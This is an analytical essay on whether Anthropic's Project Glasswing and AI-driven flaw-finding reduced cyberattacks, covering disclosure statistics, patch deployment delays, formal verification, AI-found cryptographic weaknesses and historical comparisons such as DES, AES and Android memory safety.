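If AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the extra discoveries might only lengthen the queue. Mosk tested this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and tracks when each vendor releases a fix. Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other vendors in fixing these flaws, and the margin of error rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also passed on fixes for flaws in Glasswing firms' software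 as quickly as before, typically within a day.

These figures cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their first weeks with the model. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, a pace at which 10,000 disclosures would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different organisations and severities, but it suggests a large backlog of flaws awaiting a fix or disclosure, which Mosk could not see.

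Anthropic's scanning of open-source software shows such a queue. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
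| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. More than half of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms.

VulnCheck has been the most persistent critic of these figures. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 since September, while Anthropic's public ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. But the running count of fixes, which is far higher than the ledger's, rose by about 200 in that time. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's data and found it partly justified. It also pointed out that outsiders can see only the open-source work, since the ledger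 doesn't include fixes that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software.

Early access let large companies with paid security teams fix many flaws sooner. It did much less for volunteer projects, where finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty.

### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

Glasswing also affected researchers who never had access to the model. If a company can use AI to find flaws in its own software, an outsider is more likely to find flaws that the company already knows about and won't pay for. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw published in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' software, and they were as likely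 as before to be active in a given month.

So the programme may have improved the security of software that Mythos Preview never examined. But the effect per person was small. Researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing firms' code each reported fewer flaws in it, at a rate of about one fewer every two years. Their reports about these firms had also been falling slowly during 2025, so Glasswing may not have caused the whole decline. Outsiders' reports about Glasswing firms still tripled in total because many newcomers started reporting flaws.

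### Unequal protection between countries

The firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they uncovered, relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk compares Anthropic's ban to an export control imposed by a company instead of a government. Chinese firms had their own AI tools, but these were weaker. In a US government test of how well models exploit flaws, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time, scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

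Some users of less protected products are outside China. Attacks on Chinese products mostly involve routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and combine into networks. They can then use these networks against anyone, including customers of the Glasswing firms. A programme that leaves out the makers of these devices may therefore protect its own members less well.

Some researchers turned towards Chinese products after the launch, but too few for a reliable estimate. If access to the strongest models continues to depend on nationality, a country's computer security will depend partly on whom foreign companies choose to serve.

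### Why a lower share does not mean fewer attacks

Mosk's most striking result seems to show that finding more flaws led to less harm. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Flaws also became about 70% less likely to be zero-days, that is, already in use by attackers when they became public.

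But the share would have fallen even if attackers had changed nothing. At 29 disclosures a month, a rate of 1.4% means about 0.41 exploited flaws per firm. The table keeps the 0.41 fixed and changes only the number of disclosures.

| Situation | Disclosures per firm per month | Exploited within a month | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 29 | 0.41 | 1.4% |
| Afterwards, by Mosk's estimate of the effect | 65 | 0.41 | 0.6% |
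| Afterwards, by the firms' actual average | 116 | 0.41 | 0.4% |

The actual average is higher than the estimate because it includes growth that Mosk does not attribute to access, and because a few very large companies, such as Google and Microsoft, raise it. A fall of 0.9 points from 1.4% leaves about 0.5%, which is between the last two rows, so dilution alone can explain the whole fall even if no attacks were prevented.

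More searching also lowers the share of disclosed flaws that are zero-days, almost automatically. A company often learns of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, but it finds other flaws by searching its code, so more searching adds many flaws that aren't zero-days. If the number of zero-days stayed the same, going from 29 disclosures to 65 would cut their share by 55%, and going to 116 would cut it by 75%. The measured fall of about 70% is again within that range.

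We need the number of exploited flaws to judge whether attackers did less damage. Across the Glasswing firms, about 6.5 of the flaws published each month were exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk therefore attributes the lower share to dilution, meaning that the share fell because more flaws were published.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar pattern across all software, including products whose makers had no access to Mythos Preview. In the first half of 2026, vendors and researchers disclosed 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, but newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as they had in 2024 and 2025.

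### The case that defenders got there first

Mosk's abstract nevertheless says that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", and the conclusion is similarly positive. Mosk is more careful in the detailed analysis, arguing that attackers were not yet using the extra flaws. This is necessary for pre-empting attacks, but Mosk does not claim to have shown that any attack was pre-empted.

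There are some good reasons to think defenders did prevent attacks. The extra flaws looked dangerous. A widely used scoring system estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and the average score for the Glasswing firms' flaws did not fall after the launch. The number of flaws with public attack code rose by about two thirds. If attackers had exploited the new flaws as often as you would expect from these signs, the number of exploited flaws should have gone up.

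Limited capacity among attackers would explain the same facts. A criminal group that can prepare only a few attacks a month will pick the most profitable flaws and ignore the rest, however many become public. In that case, many of the repaired flaws would never have been used, and fixing them would have prevented little harm. The scoring system cannot show which explanation is right, because its early scores depend heavily on a flaw's features, such as its type and whether attack code exists, and are weak evidence of what attackers are doing.

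Any benefit would also take time to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. The estimate of 36 extra disclosures a month at each of 13 firms adds up to about 2,800 in six months. Even if attackers would eventually have found and used only 1% of these, Glasswing spared the firms' customers 28 exploited flaws, compared with about 39 that attackers did exploit among six months' disclosures. But nobody knows whether the true share is 1%, a tenth of that or several times as much.

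Relative to the large firms outside China, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third, but the margin of error runs from 68% fewer to 38% more. That range is too wide to establish that Glasswing prevented attacks or to rule it out, so "no change" here means only that no change could be detected. Mosk calls even the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

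Evidence about flaws that AI definitely found is mixed. Garrity identified 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Publishing AI-found flaws therefore carries some risk. But of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck had linked to Anthropic by November, attackers had exploited only two.

Evidence also suggests that others would have found some of the flaws anyway. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The partners also had not found all the serious flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that a stronger internal model still found critical ones in major browsers and operating systems in the months before October.

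Glasswing likely prevented some attacks, because defenders fixed many severe flaws and attackers would probably have found at least a few of them. Its effect on total harm is unknown. Mosk's data stop when a vendor publishes a fix, so they do not show when customers installed it.

### What a longer follow-up would have to find

The study covers a period when most attackers lacked comparable tools. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) reports that attackers mostly used AI to improve their existing methods in the first half of 2026. But by October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mosk's data end on 28 October, so they cover hardly any of the period when a head start should matter most, when attackers have a similar model and the early fixes are already out.

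A longer study should count exploited flaws, especially zero-days, and ignore their share of all disclosures. This will take time, because the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month. At that rate there would be 24 in six months, and chance typically moves such a count by about 5, so a fall of a quarter, or 6, could easily be luck. Over two years there would be 96, and a fall of a quarter, or 24, would be more than twice the typical chance variation of about 10.

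Finding a suitable comparison group will become harder. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) reports that Anthropic has merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access, so fewer firms outside China will lack a strong model. Chinese firms are still barred from Anthropic's models but can use GLM-5.3.

The best remaining comparison may be between organisations that got access in April and similar ones that joined in June or later, but Anthropic has not said when most of them joined. If the early group suffered fewer attacks at first and the difference then disappeared, Glasswing reduced harm for a while. If the difference remained a year or two after both groups had equally good models, the early start had a more lasting effect, contrary to what Bono's model predicts for a contest that settles down.

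Researchers could also test directly whether attackers would have found the same flaws by running GLM-5.3 on the old versions of programs that the partners repaired in the spring, without hints about where the flaws were. If it found 40% of them, attackers with the same model could have found them too, so the early fixes removed a real risk. If it found 2%, most of the fixes were for flaws that attackers were unlikely to discover soon.

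Attacks on non-partners also matter, because attackers might follow the outside researchers to software that the partners did not repair. If exploited flaws became rarer at the Glasswing firms but correspondingly more common at other vendors, the programme would have moved harm without reducing it.

The claim that early access changes the course of harm would look wrong if the early group did no better than the later one even in the first year after attackers got comparable models. It would gain strong support if zero-days in the early group's products fell by a quarter or more, stayed lower for two years and did not increase elsewhere.

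## How quickly fixes reach the systems at risk

Mosk's data stop when a vendor publishes a fix, but a fix protects nobody until people install it. The reach premise therefore depends on how quickly people install fixes, and on whether those people include the organisations where an attack would do the most harm.

Fixing the hospital records program takes several steps: somebody finds a possible flaw, a person confirms that it is real, the vendor writes and releases a fix, and each hospital installs it. Open-source code can add another step, because other companies build it into their own products. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The repair was simple, and people running ordinary web servers could upgrade quickly. Owners of industrial control systems had to wait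 weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never got the fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

### From a possible flaw to a published fix

AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than the stages that follow. Anthropic says human checking is the slowest step in its open-source scanning. It also has yet to report many flaws that people have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity to do so.

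Maintainers are falling behind too. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws by 22 May. By 2 November they had fixed 532 more, but Anthropic had sent them about 3,500 more reports. The number of unfixed flaws reported to them had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. If maintainers kept fixing flaws at that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if no new reports arrived. The share of reports they had answered fell from 91% to 71%, partly because the newest reports had not been waiting long.

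These comparisons are rough because Anthropic removed duplicates before the November count, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But other projects are also overloaded. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs led curl and the Internet Bug Bounty to close their flaw-reporting programmes.

Well-staffed vendors do much better. Murphy and Stone cite a figure from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software and normally gives vendors 90 days to fix them. Vendors met the deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Like Lohn and Jackson, Murphy and Stone conclude that writing the fix does not cause the delay for most systems.

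### How fast attackers move

Published measurements of attackers' speed seem to contradict each other. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Among exploited flaws with public attack code, CrowdStrike found that attackers used 91% within 48 hours and the fastest within 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). But VulnCheck's median time to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

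Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each firm counts. CrowdStrike's figure leaves out flaws without public attack code, which are more work for attackers to exploit. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers start exploiting years later. The table groups Garrity's data on the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its catalogue of known attacks in those six months.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
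|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

If every user had installed a fix within a month of publication, they would have been protected in time against about 61% of these flaws. This estimate assumes that a fix existed from the start and that attackers did not use the flaws long before anyone noticed.

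Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, estimates that attackers in 2025 first exploited a flaw on average seven days before a patch was available, compared with 63 days after in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But a few very early attacks can pull the average down sharply. For example, if attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 100 days before it, the average is about seven days before the patch, even though the patch came first for nine of the ten flaws.

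Patches also help after attackers have started using a flaw. Mandiant saw at least two groups exploit a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing software SharePoint before the patch, and three more afterwards.

All these samples leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has caught attackers using. They therefore measure how fast attackers move when they do attack, not how likely they are to use any particular flaw.

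### How long installation takes

Verizon's annual report on data breaches has one of the largest samples, with 13,000 organisations. It covers the flaws that matter most to fix, those the US government lists as used in known attacks. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon collected the data before the 2026 surge in AI flaw-finding, so Mythos did not cause the decline.

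The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion records to the same report. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, counts each appearance of a flaw on a system separately. In 2025, 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a fix.

The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, and defenders closed more cases than ever. But the total number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

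Verizon's 43 days and Qualys's nine probably differ because repairing one machine is much easier than finding every machine that needs the repair. Murphy and Stone describe how staff at the credit agency Equifax responded to a warning about a serious flaw in 2017 by patching their systems within days, but missed one old web application. An attack began two months later, and the intruders took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax's policy had relied on employees knowing which software each application used.

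Patching looks slower in other samples. Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were already using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security firm Detectify examined 1,293 companies and found that 86% to 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). Detectify's percentages can be high even if companies fix most flaws quickly, because they count only flaws that are still open. If a company fixes nine flaws out of ten within a week and never fixes the tenth, almost all its open flaws will be old.

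Qualys sells tools for fixing flaws, so it benefits if customers think their current methods have failed. Its records probably also miss clinics with no technical staff, so the true picture is probably worse than they suggest. None of these sources shows how installation times have changed since April 2026, although the number of flaws to fix has kept growing. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published each month doubled in 2026.

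### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate about offence and defence applies mostly to firms like Google, which can afford to adopt every new defence. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

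Many such organisations have escaped serious attacks because there were far more easy targets than skilled criminals. Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection by letting each criminal run more attacks, helping unskilled people join in, and making culprits harder to identify. AI also gives organisations that are slow to install fixes less time, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was and AI can help them exploit it sooner. Murphy and Stone cite a researcher who gave GPT-4 the fix for a flaw in a remote-login program and got working attack code.

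Defences can improve on average while harm grows. Suppose 800 of 1,000 organisations adopt AI defences and 200 do not, while every organisation faces three times as many attempted attacks because attacks have become cheaper.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per organisation each year | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of success against the 800 | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of success against the 200 | 30% | 30% |
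| Break-ins among the 800 | 80 | 48 |
| Break-ins among the 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Total break-ins | 140 | 228 |

The average chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 14% to 7.6%, but break-ins rise by 63%. If the 200 include hospitals, much of the extra harm falls on patients.

Murphy and Stone accept that organisations that lag behind on security will benefit when their suppliers ship safer software. AI could also list an organisation's forgotten systems, which might have prevented the Equifax breach. But every organisation has a different mix of equipment, and adapting such tools to it takes money and staff that the lagging organisations lack.

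Their prediction of many more attacks rests on economic reasoning and past cases, and there is still little evidence for it. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 saw AI used in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. However, investigators may often be unable to tell whether an attacker used AI.

Better-resourced firms changed their practice after Mythos. Alspach (2026) interviewed security consultants in October for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture estimated that about 80% of clients' early interest was in patching faster, and that about 80% is now in rethinking their whole approach. More firms continuously check which systems an attacker could reach, and they fix those first. A flaw on a web server that a firewall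 shields can wait longer than one on a machine open to the internet. Severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws to fix first, because AI can chain several minor flaws into one attack.

These impressions come from people who sell security services and who describe progress as very uneven. Accenture's clients are also unlikely to be the organisations Murphy and Stone worry about most.

### Protections that users do not have to install

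Suppliers can install fixes automatically so that customers don't have to do it themselves. In 2017, the WannaCry attack spread through hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Any computer that had installed the fix automatically was safe from the attack. Equifax's own auditors had recommended automatic patching tools years before the company was breached.

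Automatic updates can stop other software from working, so a hospital may reasonably want to test an update before it reaches the computers that run its scanners. Automatic updates also depend on a supplier that still exists and still supports the product.

Safer defaults avoid some of this trouble. If the vendor of the records program turned on two-factor authentication by default, hospitals would have it unless they turned it off. That would help against stolen passwords, which no patch can fix.

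Developers can also remove flaws before they ship code. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program cannot misbehave in a specified way. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

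The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed varied inputs to a library. Claude turned 239 of these tests into formal statements and proved them for every input below 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing can only try samples. The proofs establish that the compiled test programs finish normally, without a crash or memory error, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

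The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests use. They also don't show that a program does the right thing. A library that never crashes could still let the wrong person open a patient's file. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and modelling the program's surroundings correctly.

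The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V, one family of processors, so a hospital running one of the 123 libraries on an x86 server does not automatically get the same guarantee. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 processors are much more widely used but harder to model, and presents a proof for one complete x86 program.

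Someone still has to install the corrected library. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. The benefit could then last for years, because flaws prevented before release don't need patches.

### Research or deployment

Suppose a vendor and a group of criminals get similar AI models on day 0. The vendor takes 16 days to find a flaw, 4 to confirm it and 10 to write a fix. The last hospital installs the fix 70 days later, on day 100. The table compares halving the search time with halving the installation time.

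| Change | Fix released | Last installation | Exposed days if criminals learn of the flaw from the fix | Exposed days if criminals find it on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Search takes half as long | Day 22 | Day 92 | 70 | 82 |
| Installation takes half as long | Day 30 | Day 65 | 35 | 55 |

If criminals learn of the flaw from the fix, a faster search doesn't reduce exposure, because it just moves the exposed period eight days earlier. If they find the flaw themselves, a faster search removes only 9% of the exposure, compared with 39% for faster installation. A faster search helps more when it lets everybody finish installing the fix before criminals can attack. For example, if criminals didn't get their model until day 92, a faster search would eliminate the exposure.

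Finding software flaws faster can make things worse for a hospital that can barely keep up with updates. If its staff can install ten updates a month and vendors go from releasing eight a month to sixteen, 72 updates will be waiting after a year. Vendors can prevent much of this backlog by putting many fixes into one update.

For software flaws, then, additional effort should go into deployment. Good uses include paying people to check reports and write fixes for volunteer projects, making updates automatic, and helping organisations without security staff. Abbasi objects that hiring more people to do the same work cannot close the gap, and Qualys's data partly support this. In 2025, defenders fixed 30% more cases before the flaws entered the government catalogue, but the share fixed that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Most of the money should therefore go towards reducing the number of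 fixes that need a person's attention. Some of that work is research, such as developing AI that tests whether an update will break a hospital's other software, or proofs that cover x86.

This does not apply to jailbreaks of AI models that companies run on their own servers. Users have nothing to install, and finding a safeguard that works is harder than deploying it.

Finding or preventing flaws earlier would matter more if the share of exploited flaws that attackers use on or before publication rose from 23% to well over half, because patches would then usually come too late for the first victims. It would also matter more if installation times since April 2026 turned out to have fallen to a few days, including at small organisations. A trial could directly test the value of installing patches faster by giving some clinics automatic updates and comparing their break-ins with those at similar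 clinics without them. If both groups were broken into equally often, attackers would probably be getting in by other routes, such as stolen passwords, and faster patching would deserve less money.

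## Earlier technologies in which defence caught up, or did not

Mosk could follow Project Glasswing for only about six months. Some older contests between attackers and defenders have run for decades, so they give a better idea of which gains last. But they had no comparison group, which makes it harder to tell what caused their outcomes.

### How ciphers got ahead of code-breakers

For most of history, codebreakers eventually beat cipher designers, and in the Second World War each side read many of the other's messages. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency. DES scrambles data with a secret 56-bit key, so an attacker without a shortcut must try up to 2^56 keys, or about 72 quadrillion.

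The weak point was the length of the key. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a key in 56 hours. The table shows how long the machine would have needed to try every key of a given length.

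| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | About 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | About 10^20 years |

Each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to propose a replacement for DES. They spent three years attacking each other's designs, and in 2001 NIST adopted the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of at least 128 bits. Before 2026, the best published attack on the full 128-bit version was only about four times faster than trying every key.

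Deliberate effort produced AES, but AES was not the only defence against the machine that broke DES by brute force in 1998. Users could also apply DES three times with different keys, which was slower but far beyond the reach of brute force. The AES competition's main contribution was probably a cipher that was fast enough to use everywhere and that experts trusted because they had tried and failed to break it.

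AES also protects only one part of a system. A criminal who logs in with a nurse's password can still steal a hospital's encrypted records. Cryptography therefore shows that defenders can hold off one kind of attack for a long time, but not that doing so makes computer crime rarer.

### Whether the victory is permanent

Two people who use AES must already share a key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on one over the internet, and lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The widely used RSA system, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A longer key may not help much if somebody finds a shortcut. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that the difficulty of these problems is a shaky assumption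 that AI might break.

AES has held up well against the first AI attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is impractical because the attacker would need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages. An 800-fold speed-up against the full cipher would reduce its effective key length from 128 bits to about 118, still leaving a very large security margin.

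The model did more damage to HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering for use against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, for about $100,000, the model reduced the work needed to break its smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore its strength, which would remove much of its appeal. But nobody was using HAWK yet, and cryptographers want reviews to find weaknesses before a scheme is in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing new ones.

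The next discoveries affected systems in use. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the new public-key systems it chose to withstand quantum computers.

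Neither announcement names the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied which systems the NSA wanted people to replace and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Elliptic curves are a type of public-key cryptography that protects a large share of internet connections. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other hints. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. However, cryptographers may call a system broken if it is easier to attack than it should be, even if an attack is still very expensive. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies have not cracked encryption but believe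 they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A defence can hold for decades and then weaken within months when attackers or researchers find a new way to look for shortcuts. AES has so far stayed ahead of attackers, though parts of public-key cryptography may not have.

Even so, the episode is good evidence for starting defensive work early. NIST began looking for post-quantum systems in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer that could break existing systems. When AI found a different threat, a replacement was ready. If NIST had waited until 2026, people would now have to design and test one under pressure.

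Organisations still have to install quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years over the change and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Valsorda points out that attackers may already be recording encrypted traffic to read later. A new cipher cannot protect messages already copied, so each month of delay would add to a permanent loss of privacy. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the ability to replace an algorithm quickly is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

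### The reported pause in code-breaking research

Accounts differ on what the NSA asked AI companies to do next. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI cryptography research at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. VandeHei agrees that the government asked for a pause but could not establish whether every company complied. The joint statement mentions restrictions on access to the findings, but no pause. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

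The best argument for a pause is that somebody might steal the results before people have replaced the weak systems. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worry about China in particular. But Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One Reuters source put Anthropic's loss at nearly two months of work and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that trying to break cryptography makes it stronger.

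The history of the DES cipher supports both sides to some extent. By 1974 IBM's designers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique that looks for patterns in how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. They strengthened DES against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Academics published the technique only around 1990. Secrecy kept it from some attackers for about 16 years, but also from other cipher designers, and it defeated ciphers such as Japan's FEAL.

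A secret is unlikely to last 16 years now. If Chinese models are 90 days behind, they could find the same weaknesses before even the fastest American companies have finished replacing their systems. It makes sense to delay publishing a working attack while people install the replacement. Stopping the search for weaknesses is much harder to justify, because defenders would take longer to learn which systems they need to replace.

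### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Software has no equivalent of a longer encryption key, so defenders have mostly found and fixed flaws one at a time. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether this does any good. Fixing a flaw that attackers don't know about prevents harm only if they would have found it later, and publishing the fix can alert them to the flaw.

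If a program has 1,000 flaws and researchers fix 20 a year, 98% remain for attackers to find after the first year. If it has only 40, the same effort removes half of them in that time. Rescorla tried to tell these situations apart by checking whether people reported fewer flaws in several operating systems as the software aged. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, so he found no good evidence that searching for flaws had made the software much safer.

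In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied 7.5 years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They traced each reported flaw to the version in which it first appeared and found that about 62% predated the study period. People reported these old flaws less and less often, which suggests that fewer were left to find.

The supply of flaws fell slowly, though. The typical old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. People may also have reported fewer flaws because they had lost interest in old code, in which case the supply fell less than the reports suggest. OpenBSD's developers were better than most at looking for flaws, so the result may not apply to a neglected hospital program.

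New code also adds flaws. If people find and fix half of a program's existing flaws every 2.6 years while programmers add 100 new ones a year, the number of hidden flaws will settle at about 375, where flaws are fixed as fast as they are added. The table shows two ways to lower that number.

| Situation | Hidden flaws in the long run | Fixes needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 375 | 100 |
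| People or AI find flaws ten times as fast | 37.5 | 100 |
| Programmers add a tenth as many | 37.5 | 10 |

Software ends up equally safe with a faster search for flaws or with better programming, but the faster search has to continue indefinitely and still leaves users with 100 fixes a year to install. Preventing flaws is therefore more valuable if the two cost the same.

### Removing a type of flaw at its source

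Google has done this with memory-safety flaws, a large group of flaws in Android, its operating system for phones. These flaws let a program read or change parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't touch, for instance by writing past the end of a list. Programmers using the languages C and C++ have to avoid such errors themselves, while Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

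From about 2019, Google increasingly wrote new Android code in these safer languages. It recorded 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022. Such flaws fell from 76% of all Android flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. The number fell as well as the share, so this was not just dilution of the kind seen with Glasswing.

In 2022, these made up 36% of Android's flaws but 86% of those Google rated critical.

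Google did not have to rewrite most of its old code. Its paper *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people keep finding and fixing them. It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Once new code added few memory-safety flaws, the number left in old code gradually fell, much as it had in OpenBSD.

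Switching programming languages very likely caused most of the improvement. The flaws that became rarer were the ones these languages prevent, and in 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 1,000 times fewer of them per line than its C and C++ code. Google was also testing its older code more thoroughly, which probably contributed.

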